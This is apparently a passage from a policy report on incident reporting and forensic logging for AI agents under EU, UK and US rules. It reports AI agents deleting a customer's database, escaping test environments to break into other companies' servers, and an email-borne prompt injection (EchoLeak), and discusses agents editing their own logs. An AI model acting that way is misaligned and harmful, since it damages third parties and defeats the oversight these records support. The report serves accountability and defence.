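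A four-hour recovery limit would be harder to enforce against a web host than against a bank. A bank needs a licence, pays for its supervision and employs people to deal with its regulators. If it repeatedly fails to recover in time, the regulator can restrict its business, as MAS did with DBS. A web host needs no such licence, and nobody inspects its recovery plans unless it serves regulated customers. If it missed the limit, its customers would have to notice the breach, prove it and sue.

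The costs of staffing and supervision are a further obstacle. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five employees working about 40 hours each, allowing for holidays and illness. That is one in seven of Railway's 35 people, but a negligible share of a large bank's staff. UK regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Nine very large companies can pay such fees much more easily than thousands of small hosts could.

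Financial regulators have already adapted their rules for small firms. DORA exempts some of them from its detailed rules but still requires backups, restoration measures and regular tests. The FCA will let about 90% of the firms it regulates use a single form with ten required questions to report incidents. A rule for general platforms could start from these lighter versions and require a tested backup and a short incident report, but not a second data centre or a staffed recovery desk.

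Bank rules may affect some small hosts without any new law. If a bank wants to run a service on such a host, the contract must include DORA's clauses on help and data recovery. The host may then find it simpler to offer those clauses to everyone, or it could keep them for customers who pay more. PocketOS had no regulator insisting on better terms and probably had too little bargaining power to get them on its own.

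Even if other firms had to follow all of the bank rules, outsiders would gain little. Like breach-notification laws, DORA and the UK rules protect a firm's own data and services and the people who use them. If a bank's agent broke into a server whose owner had no connection to the bank, neither regime would require the bank to tell the owner.

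## Reporting laws written for AI

Financial regulators ask what happened to a service, whatever the cause, while laws written for AI give the reporting duty to the company that made the AI. So far these laws have helped outsiders very little, even though that company often holds the only full record of what an agent did to them. The EU's main reporting duty covers few agents and will apply to almost nothing before December 2027. Two American state laws cover only extreme events, and none of these laws requires anyone to tell the victim.

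### Who reports what under Article 73

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, and corresponds to the operator. If the Act had applied to the PocketOS deletion, Anysphere would have been the provider of the coding agent and PocketOS its deployer. Anthropic would have had separate duties as the provider of the model inside the agent. Railway, as the platform, would have had no reporting role.

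Article 73 requires the provider of a *high-risk* system to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products in the country where the incident occurred. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or serves a purpose on the Act's list, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing. A general coding agent meets neither condition. The list also includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but an agent that manages a power company's servers is not one if it is meant only for automation, convenience or efficiency. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), clarifies that such a system has no safety function.

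A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms below. The explanations come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*.

| Harm | Latest date for the report | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 days after awareness | The link to the AI can be indirect, for example through a doctor who relied on a wrong analysis |
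| Serious harm to health | 15 days | Includes an injury that puts someone in hospital |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Includes the loss of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore |
| Breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Only large-scale interference, such as a recruitment system that excludes an ethnic group |
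| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | The property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage exceeds 5% of its purchase price |

These limits are maximums, and the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm or probably did. It can send an incomplete report first. The two-day limit also applies to any serious incident that breaks EU law and harms people's collective interests across several member states.

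Whether lost records count as an irreversible disruption may depend on whether a backup survives. As with the GDPR's deadline, the time limit may run out before anyone knows whether one does. In that case, under the draft, the provider should send an initial report.

The property test is hard to apply to data such as a company's booking database, which has no purchase price. Other factors in the draft are how permanent the damage is and whether it affects people's livelihoods, so a small firm could argue that losing its only customer records qualifies if the loss was permanent, but not if it recovered them the next day. A provider could argue that the draft excludes harm due to users' unexpected errors, and that leaving an account-wide token where an agent can read it was such an error. By now, though, a regulator could fairly call that mistake foreseeable.

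### The ban on altering the system

After a serious incident, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files.

The provider has to give notice before such a change but does not need permission. This should rarely delay recovery, since restoring a customer's database does not alter the AI system that deleted it. But some recovery tools, such as Replit's rollback, reset the agent's memory along with the data. Before using a similar tool, a provider would have to notify the authority and would be wise to copy the memory. The same applies to an urgent update that stops an agent from deleting more databases. A short message would be enough,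 but some countries may not have an authority to receive it. In July 2026, most EU countries were not on track to set up their market surveillance authorities by the 2 August deadline, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft's interpretation. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties, including reporting to the authority. This could make a small firm responsible for the report just after it has lost its data.

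### Where DORA or NIS2 already applies

When another EU law already requires a provider to make an equivalent report, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights for the listed high-risk uses. For example, a bank whose credit-scoring system fails for a day reports the failure only under DORA, but it has to report under Article 73 if the system rejects applicants from certain neighbourhoods.

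The draft applies the same limit to AI in power, water, gas and digital infrastructure, because NIS2 and a related law on critical services cover those sectors. This avoids duplicate reports, but it also means that the two-day limit for infrastructure failures applies to few incidents. The authority that receives the NIS2 report may know nothing about AI agents, even if it knows a lot about power stations, and the draft does not explain how the information would reach AI regulators.

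### In force, with almost nothing to apply to

The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion.

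However, the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a provider can argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk, so it has nothing to report. The amendment supports this argument by exempting systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the whole Act, including Article 73. A court could still decide that lawmakers left Article 73 in place because they wanted reports now, but a regulator would be taking a risk if it fined anyone on that basis before December 2027.

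The deployer's duty to inform the provider is in one of the postponed sections, so it does not apply yet either. Once the high-risk rules start, the exemption for older systems may matter less for agents than for other products, because companies often replace the model inside an agent and a regulator could treat that as a significant change that ends the exemption.

The Commission's guidance is also still a draft, published on 26 September 2025 and open for comment until 7 November. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the final version was still missing in late July 2026, and there has been no sign of it since. The draft is still the best guide to how the Commission reads Article 73, but it is out of date on one point. Under the amendment, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model reports to the AI Office, the Commission's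 AI regulator, which passes the information to the national authority. If Anthropic sold a high-risk agent built on Claude, it would report to the AI Office, but another company selling such an agent would report to a national authority.

### The duty on general-purpose models

Article 55 contains the reporting duty that authorities can enforce today. It covers providers of general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. Providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes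 draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025) puts the maximum fine for failing to report under Article 73 at €15 million or 3% of turnover. Providers of systemic-risk models face the same maximum.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show compliance, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories promise a first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

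The five-day category matters most for agents because the code explicitly includes cyberattacks in it, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. Meta refused when it came out in July 2025, so Meta would have to comply with Article 55 itself but could argue about what counts as undue delay. To make honest reports less risky, the Commission makes clear in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

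It is less clear whether Article 55 covers a model in testing. The Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The exclusion is hard to invoke for that incident because one of the two OpenAI models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released. The break-in of January 2026 is a harder case because Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had probably not reached the market.

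The Commission could reply that, under the Act's preamble, companies should manage systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, and that a model is no longer just being tested once it is inside someone else's servers. Both points are reasonable, but a reporting duty should not depend on which of two models did more of the hacking.

### California and New York

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reports mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed that September with SB 53, which covers developers of *frontier models*, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

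- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

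A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it still requires evidence of danger on that scale.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and lawmakers then amended, uses nearly the same list but sets a much shorter deadline.

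| Rule | Trigger | First report due | Recipient | In application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A listed harm caused by a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days after awareness | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Similar harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after the company learns its model was involved | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
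| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |

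New York's shorter deadline will rarely matter if so few events qualify. The deadline also starts when the company itself decides that an incident has occurred, so slow classification can delay the report, as it can under DORA.

### Responses to the incidents of July 2026

The EU adopted its postponement of the high-risk rules on 8 July, three days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers. The Commission has used its existing powers to respond to the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told EU officials what their models had done, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). By mid-October the EU was investigating both companies, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. In late November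 the Commission was questioning both companies about the incidents (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These cases could settle the Act's scope sooner than new legislation would.

In the United States, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argued within days of OpenAI's disclosure that the case showed the need for better information-sharing requirements. The White House followed in October with a federal reporting requirement, a significant change from relying on voluntary disclosure. But a later administration could drop this requirement more easily than a law passed by Congress. Reporting an incident to the federal government also does not by itself notify the owner of a damaged server.

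### Two incidents under each law

Suppose a coding agent deletes the booking database of a small company in the EU, and the company never recovers it. In a second case, an AI lab is testing a frontier model that it also sells in the EU, and the model enters another company's systems and copies customer records, but nobody is injured.

| Rule | Coding agent deletes the database | Model in testing enters another company |
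|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No report, since the agent is not high-risk | No report, for the same reason |
| Article 55, with the code | Probably none; within 15 days if the loss counts as serious harm to property | Within five days, if the Act covers the test |
| SB 53 | No report | Probably none |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No report | Probably none |

In the first case, the best argument for a report is that the permanent loss of a firm's records is serious harm to property. But the AI Office would probably not want a separate report on every such loss, and the model's developer might never hear of it. The company may still have to notify its data-protection authority under the GDPR.

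In the second, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the Hugging Face intrusion under the five-day limit, since it made the connection on 20 July. Anthropic identified its first three break-ins on 24 July, so it would have had until 29 July. California's deception category is the only one that might apply to either company. The state's attorney general could argue that agents which broke out of a test environment had subverted their developer's controls. OpenAI could answer that the agents deceived no one, and that copying data from a website for AI models is much less serious than killing 50 people.

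None of the four rules requires anyone to tell the victim. This matters less in the first case, because the company already knows that its data is gone. In the second, the owner of the system may not know that the model entered it. Under the code, the lab's report to the AI Office must describe the harm and identify the victim or affected group, so the AI Office could learn within days whose systems the model had entered, but it has no deadline for passing that information on to the owner.

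### One system, one event, one culprit

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the Commission's draft guidance assumes one AI system, one event and one responsible company. Its examples include pricing programs in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without any agreement, and the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading systems erased nearly a trillion dollars in share value within minutes. No single faulty system explains the outcome in either case. The paper calls for the guidance to cover harm that arises from interactions between systems and builds up over several events.

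The draft handles causes somewhat better than this suggests, because it treats a system as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, and several systems can meet that test at once. A known weakness of the test is that if two companies' agents independently send commands to delete the same database, each company can say that the data would have been lost anyway. The draft does not address this problem or say which provider should report when several could.

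The objection about repeated events is harder to answer. An agent that corrupts a few hundred registry records a week may never cause one serious incident, even if the registry is unusable by the end of the year. DORA requires most banks to combine related incidents over six months, but the draft has no similar rule.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also cite an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group used Claude by splitting its work into harmless-looking tasks. They argue that the draft would not clearly require this attack to be reported. They are probably right, but the draft covers only high-risk systems. General-purpose models fall under Article 55, where the attack fits the code's cyberattack category well.

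Their complaint that outsiders have no formal way to report has become weaker since January. The Commission has opened confidential channels for employees and users, according to JURIST, and California accepts reports from the public. But these channels only help people who know that an AI system has affected them, and most of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not know.

### Harm or compromise

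Article 73 and most categories in the state laws require a report only after harm. In computer security, the usual trigger is *compromise*, meaning that someone or something has gained access or control it should not have, whether or not damage has followed. The difference matters for agents because harm can come months after compromise. If an agent finds an administrator's password for a hospital's server, logs in and leaves, no patient has been harmed and Article 73 does not apply, even though the password still works and the agent's transcript now contains a copy of it.

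Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on input from 23 experts, argue that existing approaches to incident reporting are inadequate for agents. An ordinary AI failure may involve only one input and one output, but an agent's failure can develop over many steps. The agent may combine tools and data sources for the first time during that task, so the conditions behind the failure may never have existed in testing. An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page, and the agent that reads them may do nothing harmful until much later. If a law requires reports only after harm occurs, no report is due during the period when it is easiest to stop the agent and preserve the evidence.

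The Commission replies that the word "serious" filters out reports that need no action from authorities. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 47% of companies had had an agent incident. Without the filter, if 100,000 companies used agents and 47% of them each sent one report a year, authorities would receive 47,000 reports, about 14 times the number of major incidents that the EU financial sector reported for 2025. Even if the survey greatly exaggerates the problem, a regulator that is still hiring staff could not read them all, and the report about a hospital's password might go unread among thousands about refused logins.

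Narrow triggers therefore make sense for reports to a regulator, except for unauthorised access to other people's systems, which the code already treats separately. The filtering argument does not apply to the owner of a system that an agent has entered. A message from OpenAI about Hugging Face's servers would not have overwhelmed Hugging Face, which could have used it the same day.

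## What records an agent incident needs

A notice to a regulator or to the owner of a damaged system can contain only what somebody recorded. After an agent incident, several companies usually hold the records, and most of them are free to delete their part. An investigator needs a *forensic log*, a record complete and trustworthy enough to establish what an agent did, on whose authority, and why.

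### What a platform's ordinary log leaves out

Take the booking company whose agent deletes its database at 14:40 on 10 November 2026. Its cloud host might log the event like this:

`2026-11-10 14:40:10 | token 7f2c | delete volume 318 | from 203.0.113.24 | success`

The host's log entry shows that the volume was deleted with a valid token. An employee or an old script would have left the same entry. The entry does not show that an agent sent the command, what task the agent had, who gave it that task or what it had concluded before acting. The host could not have logged this information because it never received it.

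*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes the same gap in payment systems, where a log may record a payment without linking it to the person who wanted or approved it. The problem gets worse when several agents share a task. In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake, or whom to ask for a refund.

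### A specimen record

The invented record below covers the same deletion more fully. In this example, the operator has switched on full logging and the model runs on its developer's servers. If the operator ran an open-weight model on its own hardware, the developer would hold no records.

| Field | Specimen entry | Platform | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 November 2026, 14:40:10 | Yes | Yes | Time of the model's output |
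| Command and target | Delete volume 318 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credential | Token 7f2c, valid for the whole account | Yes | Yes | Only if the model saw it |
| Outcome | Success | Yes | Yes | If the agent returned it to the model |
| Agent and version | Coding agent, version 3.2 | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Model and version | Exact release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who gave the task | Staff account 12 | No | Yes | No |
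| Task | Fix the login error in the staging environment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Source of the credential | Read at 14:39:52 from a script for managing web domains | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning before the call | The volume probably belongs to staging | No | Often only a summary | Yes |
| Autonomy | Allowed to run any command; asked for no approval | No | Yes | No |
| Memory | Read a saved note of 2 November about volume names | No | Yes | What the model saw |
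| Delegation | Main agent passed the task to a second agent at 14:31 | No | Yes | In part |
| Session identifier | 5b19 | Only if the agent sends it | Yes | Its own identifier |

The platform's four fields are enough to find the right backup, but they don't record the cause. The operator can hold nearly all the information needed, but a small company may have logged very little of it. The developer may then be able to supply the missing text, if it still has that customer's data.

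The session identifier joins the three sets of records. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the user's software, the agent and the service each to keep its own record and pass a shared identifier along with every request, so that nobody has to rely on one central log. They also want these records stored separately from the agent, because an agent's record of itself cannot prove anything to an outsider.

This works only when the parties cooperate. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server will probably not send the identifier, so the victim would still have a time, an address and a stolen credential, but would not know whom to contact.

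*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends saving the chain of delegation as it stood at the time of the call, since the final token may not show how the agent got its authority. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests linking each call to the session, the agent's plan and the credential, so that an investigator could search for the calls in a session that used a certain token after the agent changed its plan. For the booking company, that search would return one call, the deletion.

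### Two proposals for what to keep

Ezell and colleagues start with the possible causes of an incident. A fault may lie in the system itself (its training, standing instructions or scaffolding), in its circumstances (an unclear task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page), or in one step of the agent's work, such as overlooking a warning. They identify three kinds of information an investigator would need to tell these causes apart.

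| Information | Include in the incident report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The relevant parts, without personal or other sensitive data | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation | Exact model and system version; non-sensitive settings | Training methods, evaluation results and a log of changes to each version |
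| Tool information | Each tool, its version, what it can do and what access it requires | What the agent tried to do with it, how it got access, the errors it met, and the tool's state before, during and after |

After a deletion like the one at PocketOS, the most useful entry would be how the agent got access. It would show whether the agent used the credential its operator gave it or found one in an unrelated file, since the two cases need different repairs.

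Ezell and colleagues give EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, as an example of missing information. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. But Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public notices whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. The model's reasoning trace might have shown which, and it would help in judging whether the fix was adequate.

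They suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation begins. For agents that can spend money or use people's accounts, they suggest a longer period from the start. In 2025, by their account, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers contracts under which the companies stored nothing. If an operator has such a contract and keeps poor logs of its own, there may be no record of the agent's reasoning.

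Pustozerova and colleagues had attackers in mind, so they added every read and write to the agent's memory, the notes it carries from one task to the next. An attacker can plant an instruction there. They also added the full chain of delegation, the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of the system, and all messages between agents. They argue that the description would also suit incidents the AI itself caused.

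Incident records should separate what the design allowed from what happened. An investigator should be able to compare the tools an agent could use with those it did use, the planned arrangement of agents with the one that formed during the task, and permitted autonomy with actual autonomy. If an agent writes code that exposes private data and a person approves it, the failure is partly one of review. If the agent was allowed to publish code on its own, nobody had a chance to stop it. An investigator cannot tell which of these happened if the log records only the published code.

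Some complete records will still be hard to use. An agent that works through a browser may leave a log that shows only the screen coordinates of its clicks, but an investigator needs to know that it clicked the "approve" button. Pustozerova and colleagues treat this as an open research problem, along with how much activity before and after an incident a log should cover.

Their list includes the authentication tokens the agent used. An operator should store an identifier for each token rather than the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could use any tokens that are still valid.

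Neither proposal has been properly tested. Ezell and colleagues apply theirs to EchoLeak using public information, and Pustozerova and colleagues rely on expert opinion. Nobody has shown which of these fields investigators need most, so a regulator that wanted a short list of mandatory fields would have to choose them by judgement.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

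Like the Act's other high-risk rules, the three articles do not apply before December 2027 and will not cover most coding agents. They also impose duties on a platform only if it is the provider or deployer of the system.

As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, the articles list no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Lawmakers were more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, which must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match and who checked the result. A similar list for agents would therefore have a precedent.

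Six months can also be too short. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and on 2 March an agent reads the page and saves the instruction to its memory. The agent then sends a copy of every large invoice to an outside address, a few times a month. The company notices on 1 October, but it may have deleted the records of 2 March on 2 September. It could then see the invoices leaving from April onwards, but it would not know which page to block or whether other agents had read it.

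Something similar could have happened with the January 2026 break-in, which Anthropic discovered in August. A company that kept transcripts for exactly six months would have deleted its January transcripts by the end of July. A better rule for memory would be to keep the record of each write for as long as the agent can read the note, and for six months after that.

### Standards in progress

Several organisations are writing standards that could supply the missing fields. None has finished.

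The broadest logging standard is ISO/IEC 24970, from the two main international standards bodies. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists the usual parts of a log entry: a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a level of severity. Under the draft, companies choose which events to log according to risk, so two agents could both comply and keep very different records. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard, builds on it. If the EU formally adopts the European standard for the AI Act, regulators will presume that a company following it meets the Act's logging requirement.

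OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, is more useful for recording individual tool calls. It defines common names for the data that software reports about its own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include the agent's identifier and version, the model and the conversation. But the project advises against recording instructions, inputs and outputs by default, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also make the arguments and result of a tool call optional. If an agent deletes a volume by typing a command into a general command-line tool, the default record shows that it used the tool but omits the command.

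The format also has no field for who authorised the agent to act or whether a person approved the call, both of which an auditor needs to know. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* explains that the format was written for programmers looking for bugs, who need to know which version of the software ran.

In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on how to identify agents and control what they may do. One aim is to trace an action to the agent that took it and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The project would mostly adapt existing login and permission standards, which should make adoption easier for platforms.

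Individuals have also submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. One draft, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), requires each record to identify the agent, its version, the session, the action and the outcome. Each record must also state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. A record written beforehand, in storage the agent cannot reach, survives even if the action destroys the agent's own files. It can also show that a control refused a command before the command ran. Sharif presents the format as a way to comply with Article 12 from August 2026, but that date has since been postponed.

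| Work | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in spring 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*; the European catalogue gives June 2027 for publication |
| European logging standard, prEN 18229-1 | Draft of May 2026, out for comment |
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Still marked "Development"; no official release by 21 August 2026, according to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* |
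| NIST's agent identity project | More than 600 responses to the concept paper; a demonstration project planned, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* |
| Agent Audit Trail | One author's draft; expires on 19 February 2027 |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Two authors' draft; expires on 11 March 2027 |

The IETF has not endorsed either of the last two drafts. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it.

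### Making a log hard to alter

An agent with broad access may be able to edit its own log, and a company facing a lawsuit has a reason to edit the agent's log. A *hash chain* makes such edits visible. Each record in the chain includes a hash, which is a short code calculated from the text of the record before it.

In a toy version of this, each record has a number that stands for its text. The record's hash is the last two digits of the sum of that number and three times the previous record's hash.

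| Record | Number | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a token from a file | 41 | 0 | 41 + 0 = 41 | 41 |
| Agent deletes volume 318 | 27 | 41 | 27 + 123 = 150 | 50 |
| Agent reports that it has finished | 63 | 50 | 63 + 150 = 213 | 13 |

If someone changes the second record to "agent lists the volumes", which has the number 28, its hash becomes 51. The third record still contains the old hash, 50, so the change is obvious. To hide it, the person must also recalculate the third record, whose hash becomes 16. Anyone outside the company who kept a copy of the original final hash, 13, can still detect the forgery.

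A forger could easily find a different text with the same two-digit hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose hashes have 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find a matching text for those.

The outside copy is essential because without it, someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash or cut off the last few records undetected. A draft on the IETF model also has the log's operator, instead of the agent, sign each entry with a key that the agent does not have. But a hash chain protects only what was recorded, so if the agent's software left out the deletion or recorded it wrongly, the chain will preserve the mistake.

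Keeping tamper-evident records adds little delay. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds when software checked each action beforehand and wrote a tamper-evident record. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls would take about eight seconds longer. They also found that investigators can partly recover information about responsibility when ordinary logs are missing, but partial recovery is a poor substitute for a tamper-evident log.

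### Better logs as a default: Microsoft's email service

Few small companies change their tools' default settings, so those defaults largely determine what an investigator will find. Microsoft learned this in 2023, after hackers whom the company linked to China obtained one of its signing keys and used it to forge access tokens. Microsoft's servers accepted the tokens, which let the hackers read email at more than 20 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments.

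The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, in June 2023. Its security staff had written an alert based on a log that shows when someone opens items in a mailbox. Microsoft provided that log only to customers with a more expensive licence. Customers without that licence could have suffered the same intrusion and had no record of which messages the hackers had read.

After public criticism and talks with the US government, Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would give customers on its standard plan this log and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. It also extended standard retention from 90 to 180 days. Federal agencies received the expanded logs in February 2024.

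The case shows that a large platform can make detailed logs free for everyone without being legally required to, although this one did so only after an intrusion into government email. A cloud host could likewise give every customer a log of destructive commands and the token used to issue each one. The precedent applies only to the platform's part of the specimen record, because the host never receives the agent's task or reasoning.

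### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

The most serious objection to a complete log is that it copies everything the agent read. An agent that answers customers' emails would leave a second archive of those emails for a thief to break into. Under the GDPR's data minimisation principle, a company may keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Investigating incidents is a legitimate purpose, but it does not justify keeping every customer's messages for years.

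An incident record can store hashes in place of the text. Sharif's format does this, and *Clawed and Dangerous* recommends it where privacy matters. If the company still has the original email, it can use the hash to prove that the agent read exactly that version. If the email is gone, an investigator cannot use the hash to find out whether it contained a hidden instruction. Hashes of short data are also easy to reverse. A computer that tries a billion ten-digit phone numbers a second can test all ten billion in ten seconds.

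OpenTelemetry has a more promising suggestion for live systems, which is to store the sensitive content separately and put only a reference to it in the log. The company can then restrict the content to a few investigators and delete it earlier. For the booking company, records of the deleted volume, the token, the session and the person who gave the task would contain almost no customer data, so keeping them for two years would do little harm to anyone's privacy. The company could delete the full text of what the agent read much sooner, unless it has found an incident.

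Storage cost is a weaker objection for most operators. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, each with 200 calls. If it saves only the new text at each step, about 10 kilobytes, it produces two gigabytes a day, or 360 gigabytes in 180 days. Storing 360 gigabytes costs about $7 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Saving the model's entire input every time, at 400 kilobytes a call, would cost $288 a month. A developer that serves millions of operators pays far more, and tools that make logs searchable cost more than plain storage. According to *Authorization Architectures*, the links that show which data influenced which action are the most expensive part to record and search.

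Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Reasoning traces and standing instructions can help a competitor copy a product, which is one reason some developers show customers only a summary of the reasoning. The concern is real, but a company can keep a record without publishing it. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators examine sensitive material on the developer's premises.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company so that its mandatory incident report reveals confidential information. They recommend reports that use standard categories instead of free text, with different levels of detail for the public, researchers and courts. They model this on European aviation law, which requires reports of safety events but also requires the removal of identifying details and protects the people who report.

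### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

Asking the agent what happened, as PocketOS's founder did, is the easiest way to investigate, but a model cannot reliably report its own reasons. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer, where the agent's explanation is only a record of what it said about the transfer. To find out where the account number came from, an investigator has to search the saved records for its first appearance, which may be in the user's request or in an outside document the agent read.

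The same method works for the booking company's token, which first appears at 14:39:52, when the agent opened the script for managing domains. This finding doesn't depend on the agent's later account.

The reasoning an agent writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, but it can still mislead. Ezell and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. If the agent wrote before the deletion that the volume probably belonged to staging, the investigator can check whether anything it had read supported that assumption. To test whether the assumption caused the deletion, the investigator would have to rerun the same model version on the same inputs, with and without a label clearly marking the volume as live data. Each condition would need several runs, because the same model can act differently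 each time. The test also depends on the developer still offering that version.

### Logs that nobody reads

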